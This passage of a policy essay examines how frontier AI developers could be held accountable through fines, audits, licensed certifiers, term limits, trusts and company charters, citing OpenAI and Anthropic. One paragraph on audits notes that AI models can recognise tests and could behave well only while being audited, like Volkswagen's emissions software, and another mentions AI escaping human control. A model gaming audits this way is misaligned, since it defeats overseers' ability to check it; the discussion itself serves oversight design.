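European fines could deter far more profitable violations than fines under SB 53. If a company has a 40% chance of paying the full $1 million under SB 53, the fine deters only violations that would bring in less than $400,000. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which at the same odds would deter violations worth up to $600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the company more than the fine. But both fines are maximums, and the Commission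 has been able to penalize AI developers only since August.

Neither state law requires anyone outside a company to check whether it follows its framework. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to rely on what companies publish, on incident reports and on employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers. The chance of detecting a quiet violation is probably well below 50%.

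SB 53 should be judged by the evidence it produces as well as by its fines, because producing evidence is one of its supporters' aims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. That approach is sensible while nobody knows which practices work best. So far, though, the law relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its capacity for assessment. A compulsory audit would fit easily into the existing law, since each company has already published a standard for the auditor to apply.

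The European code of practice comes closest to requiring audits. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign must obtain independent outside evaluations of their riskiest models if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that a shortage of evaluators could limit this requirement. They also noted in January that Meta and Chinese companies had not signed. The Commission's own power to evaluate models matters more for companies that have not signed, because it applies to them too. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

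### Weak standards, rehearsed tests and old reports

Audits need a standard, and AI has no settled one. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. An auditor can check a company against its own promises instead, but this rewards companies that promise little, and many of their promises are too vague to check. Financial auditing also began before its rules were complete, and some questions about AI are already clear enough to audit. An auditor could check whether a company tested the version it released, whether it reported every result, and whether anyone approved an exception to the safety rules, even while experts continue to argue about how much risk is acceptable.

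Honest auditors can also come to see things as their clients do, because they spend months with a company's staff, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work there. The Gujarat results are encouraging, because auditors there changed their behaviour quickly when a second team checked their readings. But Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI at the end of 2025, many of them for governments. Choosing at random among two or three qualified teams would offer much less protection.

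Companies may also aim to pass the audit rather than to be safe. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it ran. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model could behave the same way without anyone at the company intending it, since some models can already tell when they are in a test. Auditors can keep their tests secret, change them often, examine how a model behaves with real customers, and look for signs that the company trained it on the test questions. None of these measures would be reliable against a model that is very good at recognising tests, so auditors should also examine safeguards that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as limits on what it can access.

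Time is another difficulty, because a developer can change a model within days, while a second-level audit takes months. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Auditors would review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and automatically monitor the working product for changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse if any of them changed. Monitoring of this kind is still at an early stage, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. Until they do, an audit of how a company makes decisions will stay valid longer than an audit of any one model.

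A good audit can still mislead people who expect too much of it. The public tends to think that a clean report on a company's accounts rules out fraud, while the auditor has promised only a reasonable search for significant errors. Accountants call this the expectations gap. The gap would be wider with AI. A customer who hears that a model has passed an audit may not know that the auditor had three weeks and took the company's documents at face value. The four levels help only if companies must state the level whenever they advertise the result.

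### Licensed private certifiers

Governments could audit AI developers directly, and the British and American institutes that test models already do some of this work. But governments often struggle to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more, and their procedures change slowly. They could instead license private certifiers. The government decides what a certifier must check and how independent it must be, and can withdraw the certifier's licence. The certifier does the technical work, and a developer needs its approval to release a model or to win public contracts.

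The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version called regulatory markets. Governments would set safety outcomes and require companies to buy regulation from licensed private providers, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Brundage and colleagues support a related arrangement in which private auditors answer to a public body modelled on the PCAOB. They argue that it would also spread power, since no single institution would control AI oversight. This is a serious advantage when the government is a customer of the developers and may want to favour some of them.

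Private certification has worked where buyers insist on it. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods in the United States for more than a century, and manufacturers pay for its approval because many shops and insurers expect it. Private certification has also failed badly. The French company PIP made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from a private German certifier, TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each one. In American aviation, the government let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

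Competition between certifiers conflicts with the lesson of Gujarat. If developers can choose their certifier, a strict one loses customers to a lenient one. Having the government assign certifiers prevents this, but also removes much of the pressure to find cheaper methods. To keep some competition, the regulator could pay certifiers from a levy, repeat a random sample of their tests, and give more work to those whose findings the repeat tests confirmed.

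A regulator also needs enough certifiers for its threat to withdraw a licence to be believable. When Andersen collapsed, the five largest accounting firms became four. In 2005, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to fraud in selling tax shelters, and American prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of leaving only three large firms. An AI regulator with two or three qualified certifiers would face the same problem from the start, so it would need smaller penalties that it could use, such as fines, public findings and a temporary ban on new clients.

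Certification becomes riskier if it also shields developers from lawsuits. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given certified developers some protection, but it did not pass that year. Such protection would encourage developers to seek certification when no law requires it, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable and remove one of the few large penalties they now face. A safer version would let a court treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took care, and would withdraw even that benefit if the developer had hidden something from the certifier.

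## Term limits and rotation in office

Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant was presumably meant to stop auditors from growing too close to its managers. Rules like this limit how long one person holds a position, however well that person does the job. People often confuse four of them:

- A fixed term ends on a known date, but the holder can seek another. Anthropic's trustees serve one year at a time.
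- A limit on reappointment caps the number of terms. Americans can elect the same person president only twice.
- Forced rotation gives the work to somebody else after a set period. American accounting firms must change the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years.
- A power to dismiss lets somebody remove the holder early. Boards normally have this power over chief executives, who seldom face any of the other three rules.

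Only a limit on reappointment and forced rotation remove people who are doing well, which makes them term limits in the strict sense.

### What a limit costs

Officials who want to stay in office have a reason to please whoever decides whether they stay. A term limit removes that reason in their last term, and it also forces out experienced officials. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) uses a model of American state governors to separate these effects.

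Suppose half the candidates for governor are competent. Incompetent governors always fail, while competent ones always succeed if they work hard and succeed 60% of the time if they coast. Voters re-elect anyone who succeeds. If governors can serve only one term, none has a reason to work hard, so 30% succeed. With a two-term limit, first-term governors work hard if they want a second term enough, and 50% succeed. Those who win re-election are all competent, but they coast, so 60% succeed. Without a limit, re-elected governors are competent and still have a reason to work hard, so they all succeed.

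The case for term limits starts from doubts that voters can always remove a governor who fails. The model assumes they can, and on its assumptions a limit looks like a mistake. But a leader who stays long enough can fill the courts and the party with people who owe their jobs to the leader. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe a limit as a precommitment that restricts a country's ability to keep a popular leader, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast.

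Smart and Sturm point out in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that politicians with less to gain from re-election are more likely to act on their own preferences in their first term, so voters learn sooner what kind of politician they have elected. A two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off overall.

### Governors and mayors in their last terms

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared American governors who could run again with those who could not, using data from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending were higher under governors in their last permitted term, but only if the governor was a Democrat. When they extended their data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared.

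Alt and colleagues found a likely reason. Most of the early limits allowed a single term, and many states later changed to two. In 14 states that made this change, first-term governors who could run again spent about 5% less per person than first-term governors who could not, a difference that reflects the wish for re-election. Governors in a second and final term spent about 4% less than those in a first and final term. Neither group could run again, so this difference reflects the second-term governors' experience and the voters' choice to keep them, which the study cannot separate. As more states allowed two terms, the better quality of last-term governors hid the effect of their weaker incentives on spending.

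Low spending is a debatable sign of good government, but economic growth was also about 0.7 percentage points a year higher under first-term governors who could seek re-election than under those who could not.

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used federal audits of 496 municipalities, chosen by lottery, to compare mayors in their first and second terms. First-term mayors misappropriated 27% less, or about $55,000 less in a municipality that received $2 million in federal money.

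The gap between first-term and second-term mayors might exist because second-term mayors are a different kind of politician or govern a different kind of town. Ferraz and Finan therefore looked at towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won or lost, and separately compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. The gap remained in both comparisons. But it was small in places with local media or a local public prosecutor.

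A larger study makes the effect look less dependable. In *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025) used a language model to read 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption on record, but the differences in the number of cases and the share of money involved were small and could have been due to chance. The effect was close to zero from 2005 to 2012 and strong again from 2013. Prosecutions may explain part of this, since mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were prosecuted more often than those elected before or after.

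Both Brazilian studies suggest that the wish for re-election matters most when little else restrains an official. This seems to count against term limits for the heads of AI companies, who face few other restraints, but only if someone might refuse to keep them on, because a leader whose job is secure doesn't have to behave well to keep it.

### How presidents get round their limits

Anyone can check compliance with a term limit by counting the years, whereas a safety audit needs experts. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, think this is why no president in their survey simply ignored the limit. The survey covers 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time in office ended. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and the share was about half outside the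 strongest democracies.

There were 60 attempts, and 67% of them succeeded. The table sorts them by the main method.

| Method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 33% |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

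Most of these numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they show how many methods there are. Courts rarely helped enforce the limits. Only Colombia's constitutional court stopped a president, while courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions. Public resistance defeated most of the amendments that failed, including the one in Burkina Faso, where protesters set fire to the parliament.

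An AI company has no voters who could protest, and its staff may take the leader's side. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days.

Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarian leaders are more likely to obey a term limit that lets them return later, and that rivals can grow stronger while they are away. Such a limit works only if the leader really gives up power. Vladimir Putin handed the Russian presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008, kept control as prime minister, and became president again in 2012.

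### New partners and new audit firms

Audit rotation resembles the oversight of AI companies more closely than elections do. It is meant to bring in a newcomer who will question what a predecessor had come to accept. American rules require a new partner but let the firm stay indefinitely, as CFO Dive notes. European rules require a new firm after ten years, or after as many as 20 if the company puts the audit out to bid, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

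There is little evidence that mandatory rotation of audit partners improves audits. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential data from the American audit regulator for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 companies and 2,385 forced changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). They found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* also found no material improvement, and it found limited evidence that serious errors become more likely after a change.

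The most favourable American result comes from *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017), which found that after a change of partner, companies discovered and announced more errors in accounts already published, although new errors were no rarer. A new partner may therefore be better at finding old mistakes than at preventing new ones. That would still be useful in AI, where a safety team can carry the same doubtful assumption from one model to the next.

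Researchers disagree about whether changing the whole audit firm works better than changing only the partner. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that new firms in Europe reassessed which parts of the accounts needed most attention, whereas new partners might not. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Audit* examines Italy, which required both kinds of rotation, and attributes the likely benefit to the change of partner. In any case, the shortage of qualified AI auditors would make it hard to keep rotating firms for long.

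Rotation can also reduce effort near the end of a term. Winn's *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* reports an experiment in which experienced auditors put in less effort in the year before they had to hand over a client, and more when an inspection was likely. An AI auditor's last year on a client would be a good time for a second team to repeat some of the tests.

### One-year terms for Anthropic's trustees

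No frontier AI developer is known to limit how long its chief executive may serve, so there is no direct evidence on what term limits do at AI companies. The argument has to rely on evidence about governors, mayors, presidents and auditors.

Anthropic sets terms for the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors to the company's board. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, its board had chosen five trustees, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Two of the five, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, stayed until January 2026, so their fellow trustees must have renewed their terms. Neil Buddy Shah, the first chair, was still chair then. Anthropic's announcements mention no cap on renewals.

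Whether such short terms weaken a trustee's independence depends on who decides on renewal. A trustee who wants another year has to please the other trustees, whereas a governor has to please voters. The trustee may also have to please the company, since Anthropic (2026) describes new trustees as selected "in consultation with Anthropic". It does not explain how much weight that consultation carries, or whether it also covers renewals. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes one reason to stay, but a seat on the trust still brings prestige and influence.

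The main danger of one-year terms is that a trustee who objects too often will not be given another, and nobody will have to dismiss the trustee or explain why. One year is also a short time to learn how a frontier developer works. But short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has become disengaged or developed a conflict of interest, which was a sensible precaution for a body that Anthropic called an experiment.

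Institutions that want independent members often appoint them for a single long term, so that they have no renewal to hope for. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve one term of 12 years, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve one of eight. Anthropic's trust could give each trustee one five-year term, with one seat falling vacant every year, and allow removal only for misconduct or a conflict of interest. Losing the incentive of reappointment would matter little, because it never made trustees answer to the public.

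Trustees who choose their successors may choose people who think as they do, so the trust could keep overlooking the same things even as its members change. Longer terms would not solve this problem. An outside body could fill one or two of the seats, but it too would need to be independent of the company.

### Founders who face no limit

The table shows how long the heads of the main American developers have been in charge, and who has the votes.

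| Company | Chief executive | Since | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, a co-founder | 2021 | Seven co-founders together hold 50.1% on general matters |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | 2015 | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, a co-founder | 2004 | Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, a co-founder | 2019 | Altman has no controlling vote |
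| xAI | Elon Musk, the founder | 2023 | Musk has control |

The newest arrangement is Anthropic's, whose October 2026 share filing created five classes of stock and offered only one for sale. Lichtenberg (2026) compares this structure with those of other founders in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The co-founders' 50.1% comes from a single special share, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, while the trust elects most of the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that the trust will take over once enough of them have left. The founders' control therefore has no set end date.

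Zuckerberg does not need anyone's approval to stay, so a term limit would not remove a useful incentive, but Meta would lose his experience and whatever stability he provides. At OpenAI, by contrast, the board can dismiss Altman, which gives him a reason to satisfy it, and a final term would weaken that reason.

The founders who most need a term limit can escape it most easily. A founder with most of the votes could replace directors who insisted on the limit, or hand the title to a loyal deputy and go on giving instructions, as Putin did. A rule for founders would have to cover voting power as well as job titles. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants shares with extra votes to lose them within seven years of a company's listing. Founders would have to accept such a rule when they sell shares, because they are unlikely to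 agree to it later.

Ending a founder's control could also make a company less careful. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's structure may protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. If those investors gained the founder's votes, they might choose a chief executive who released models sooner. An expiry date for founders' votes is a good idea only if something else, such as an independent board or a regulator, can resist pressure from investors.

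### A term that ends a month too soon

Suppose a developer limits its chief executive to eight years. The term ends on 30 June, a month before the company expects to finish a model that could put it decisively ahead of its rivals. The chief executive asks the board for another six months.

There is a case for letting a chief executive stay past the end of a term to finish work on a model. The chief executive knows the model, the staff and the officials who will want to be consulted, and a newcomer might miss a warning. Gipper and colleagues found that changes of audit partner were more disruptive when several members of the team were new at once. A leader in the last month of a term might also rush the model's tests to release it before leaving.

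The case against extending a chief executive's term for an important upcoming model is stronger than the case for it. Developers release models so often that almost any term would end just before an important release, so the same excuse would nearly always be available. The board would also rely on the chief executive to tell it how good the model was and when it would be ready. Most importantly, a model that gave the developer a decisive lead could make the chief executive very hard to remove, so an exception for it would suspend the limit when it was most needed.

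A developer could reduce the disruption of a handover by appointing the successor a year ahead and giving them full access to test results. Accounting firms similarly have the next partner shadow the current one before taking over. During the last month of the old term and the first two months of the new one, releasing a major model or using it to build the next would need approval from both the successor and the independent directors. Urgent security fixes would be exempt.

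If the successor fell ill or withdrew, a body that the chief executive did not appoint could grant one 90-day extension. The company would have to leave the new model unused during that time, so the chief executive could not stay on to launch it. The delay would hurt the company if a rival were only weeks behind, and a board that thought the rival reckless would be tempted to waive the rule. A term limit would make it harder for one person to turn the company's lead into permanent control, but it would not slow the race, because the new chief executive would face the same rival.

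## Boards, trusts and charters that limit a company's leaders

A rule that a company's leaders can repeal on their own, such as a founder's term limit, does not bind them. Whether the rules they make for themselves limit them therefore depends largely on who else must agree to a change.

A company document works as a constitution only if it divides power between people who can check one another and the people it restrains cannot change it alone. Most of the safety documents that AI developers publish fail the second condition, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, is harder to change because shareholders normally have to approve changes. Companies do still change their charters. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic promised in its 2021 charter to develop AI for the "cultural,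 social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 gives the purpose as humanity's "long term benefit".

### OpenAI's board in 2023

In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed fellow co-founder Elon Musk that it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". The political economist Andy Hall quotes the email in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). OpenAI was then a non-profit. When it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, it left the non-profit's board in charge. Investors received a capped share of the profits and no say over who sat on the board, so the directors were legally free to put the public's safety first.

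On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them. They explained little else. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman returned four days after he was dismissed (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), and most of the directors who had removed him left.

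Nobody seriously doubted that the board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal failed because the company could not run without its staff, who wanted him back. The directors had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so it could not have stopped the release.

Altman's dismissal and return are only indirect evidence on whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. If the directors could have shown staff a failed safety test, more of the staff might have supported them. The board's defeat was also only partial, since Altman came back without his board seat and regained it only after the review ended in March 2024.

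### What OpenAI agreed with California

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares.

Because a charity's assets serve a public purpose, state attorneys general supervise how charities use them. California's attorney general could have challenged OpenAI's restructuring in court, but agreed not to in return for a set of promises. Under this agreement, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, even though it owns only about a quarter of it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards.

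Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or somebody he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision, but somebody has to bring it the evidence first. If the reported emails about skipped security checks are accurate, executives were able to rush the tests despite staff objections. A committee that saw only the finished results might not have noticed that the tests were rushed.

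The committee's independence is also uncertain. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the foundation would mainly have handed out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

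The committee is not known to have halted a release against the company's wishes. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 did not test this power, since the company had already decided against releasing the model. Still, of all the documents that restrain AI developers, the agreement with California comes closest to a constitution, because OpenAI cannot rewrite it alone and did not choose the official who represents the state.

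Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He had given the non-profit tens of millions of dollars, and he argued that its leaders had betrayed the charitable mission he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial. The restructuring went ahead, and in November 2026 the foundation and the company still had the structure agreed with California. Musk had the money and determination for a long case, but he also owned a competing AI company, which made it harder to treat him as the public's representative.

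### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could not forbid the release themselves, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI points out. They would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them. That majority would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the model could be released before they did so.

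It isn't clear that the board has the last word on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule sending such decisions to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those decisions include releases.

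The trustees have better rights to information than OpenAI's directors seem to have had in practice in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board. The company can refuse a request in order to protect its customers' confidential information, or if the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are reasonable, but trustees still have to know enough about the company to ask for the right information.

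The trust can also temporarily lose its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026. The other six directors could then split three to three, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie. He could therefore have won a vote that all of the trust's directors opposed. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat promptly.

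Nobody has reported the trust trying to stop a release. Amodei announced the delay of 30 November himself, so it does not show what would happen if the trustees wanted a delay and the executives did not.

### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust's powers in 2023:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
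- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees. The necessary majority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

Morley and colleagues call the shareholders' power to override the trustees a failsafe. It gives investors some protection if the trustees become incompetent or pursue their own aims, but it also lets investors remove trustees' powers for doing their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders did not know how large a majority shareholders needed for an override. The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no override, and loops concluded that it must be in the agreement.

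The flotation in November then changed the balance of power among shareholders. In September, Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for seven of its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders' special share now carries 50.1% of the votes and decides the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. That percentage does not shrink when Anthropic issues more ordinary shares. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the founders can decide how to cast the special share's votes. If no four agree, those votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

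Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust together with the employees, but not alone. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes "only on certain limited matters", presumably including changes to the trust.

This arrangement narrowly passes the test of a constitution, because the founders need other people's consent, but they hire and lead those people and pay them partly in shares. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff could help overrule its trust by voting, without risking their jobs.

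Employees would not necessarily side with the founders. Some of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution. They also know more about the models than outside shareholders do, so they can better judge whether the trustees have made a mistake. But if the trustees wanted to delay a valuable model, they would be asking thousands of employees to accept a loss and would need to show them the evidence quickly.

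KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down a hostile buyer, because replacing most of the board then normally takes two annual elections. They also make it harder for ordinary shareholders to remove directors who perform badly.

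For now, Anthropic's founders have influence in bodies that an outsider might expect to check them. Stock exchange rules exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls most of the board seats. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent, with two members from outside the company, the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

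### Meta has no comparable check

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can release a model without the agreement of a foundation, a trust or an outside committee. Staff and directors can advise against a release, but he holds a majority of the votes and can replace any director who opposes him. In 2019, about two-thirds of outside shareholders' votes supported a proposal for an independent board chair, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it.

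Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures are better than that, even though neither has yet stopped a release. A chief executive who has to explain a decision to informed people with some power over it will probably think it through more carefully, and may put off a release they expect those people to oppose. Outsiders would never hear about such a delay.

### Hall's case against company constitutions

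In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Hall finds it thoughtful but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. If Anthropic wanted Claude's help with something the document forbids, it could train the model to think differently.

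Hall calls this "enlightened absolutism" and compares it to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who abolished torture. Frederick's successors did not share his values, and no institution held them to those values. The Prussian state collapsed within weeks when Napoleon attacked it in 1806, twenty years after Frederick's death.

Hall argues that a real constitution needs divided power, rules that the powerful have reasons to keep, and institutions that outlast their founders. He takes the idea of self-enforcing rules from North and Weingast's account of England after 1688. He also distinguishes three dangers that are often confused: a company could become too powerful for anyone to regulate, a government could use AI to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could escape human control. All three involve unchecked power, but they need different checks.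 For instance, a government might restrain a company that had become too powerful, but it could hardly be trusted to restrain itself.

As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent these three kinds of dictatorship. A contract would guarantee the board access to Anthropic's safety tests, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, and an employee petition could trigger the same delay. If Anthropic would not accept that, the board could at least have the right to warn the public.

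Hall is right about Claude's constitution, which is a set of instructions for a product. His criticism fits Anthropic's corporate structure less well. He wrote in January that Anthropic still selected the board and that the trust was expected to choose a majority later. The trust can now choose a majority, and Anthropic's executives cannot take that right away by themselves. But the trustees' power is indirect, whereas the board Hall proposes could act on a release within days.

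The petition is the best part of the proposal because it deals with the information problem. Engineers often learn of a danger first, and Hall points out that managers overruled or ignored them before the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the 737 MAX crashes. The petition would need a signature threshold high enough that a few unhappy employees could not stop every release, and a way to keep signers' names from managers.

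The delay has two weaknesses. Anthropic could release the model after 90 days whatever the review had found, so the board could give a regulator or a court time to act but could not itself block the release. More seriously, a company could gain power from a model without releasing it, by using it internally to design the next model or to find weaknesses in other people's computers. A board meant to prevent a company from becoming a dictator would also need the power to delay important internal uses.

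### Legal powers and a reason to use them

An outside body also needs a motive to act. James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, wanted each branch of government to have both the means and "personal motives" to resist the others, rather than relying on officials' virtue. A developer's constitution needs to provide the same combination, since the people who could object to a release today tend to have only one of the two.

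| Who might object | Legal power | Reason to use it, or not to |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Can enforce the agreement with OpenAI | Wants voters' approval, but also wants large employers to stay in the state |
| Anthropic's trustees | Can replace four directors | Care about the mission and their reputations, but gain nothing personally from a fight |
| Anthropic's larger shareholders | Can sue if directors ignore the public purpose | Usually lose money from a delay |
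| Employees | Can leave, and at Anthropic can vote on limited matters | Would share in any disaster, but own shares that a delay might make less valuable |
| Everyone else | Almost none until a model has harmed them | Would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe |

The last row of the table reflects the law on standing, which determines who may bring a case to court. In the United States, an attorney general can usually sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, while ordinary members of the public cannot. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, lets only shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it is supposed to. At a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Someone injured by a model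 can sue for damages, but cannot ask a court beforehand to make the directors consider public safety.

The trust has a similar gap, because it exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could take negligent trustees to court. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They would have good reason to sue trustees who were too strict, but the people most at risk from lenient trustees could not sue.

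Giving everyone the right to sue would not be enough, because hardly anyone would find it worth the cost. Suppose a lawsuit costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of preventing $1,000 of harm to each of 100 million people. The expected benefit is $20 billion for the public but only $200 for each person, so everyone would prefer that someone else pay for the lawsuit. Developers face the same collective action problem when each hopes the others will be cautious.

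Under the US False Claims Act, private people can sue over fraud against the government on its behalf and typically keep between 15% and 30% of the money they recover. A similar scheme could reward an employee or a safety organisation that proved a developer had broken its charter. It would also attract weak cases from people hoping for a settlement, and rivals could use it to hinder the developer. A court could limit the abuse by hearing only claims about specific duties, such as giving the trustees information they had asked for.

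A cheaper remedy would be to pay a particular body to act for the public. Anthropic could probably name an independent organisation in the trust agreement as another enforcer, with a guaranteed budget for lawyers and technical advice. The organisation would need access to the agreement, and its staff should not be people who hope for jobs or grants from Anthropic. Its budget should not depend on how often it sues, since it might have no complaints because the company is being careful.

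### Rivals and shareholders

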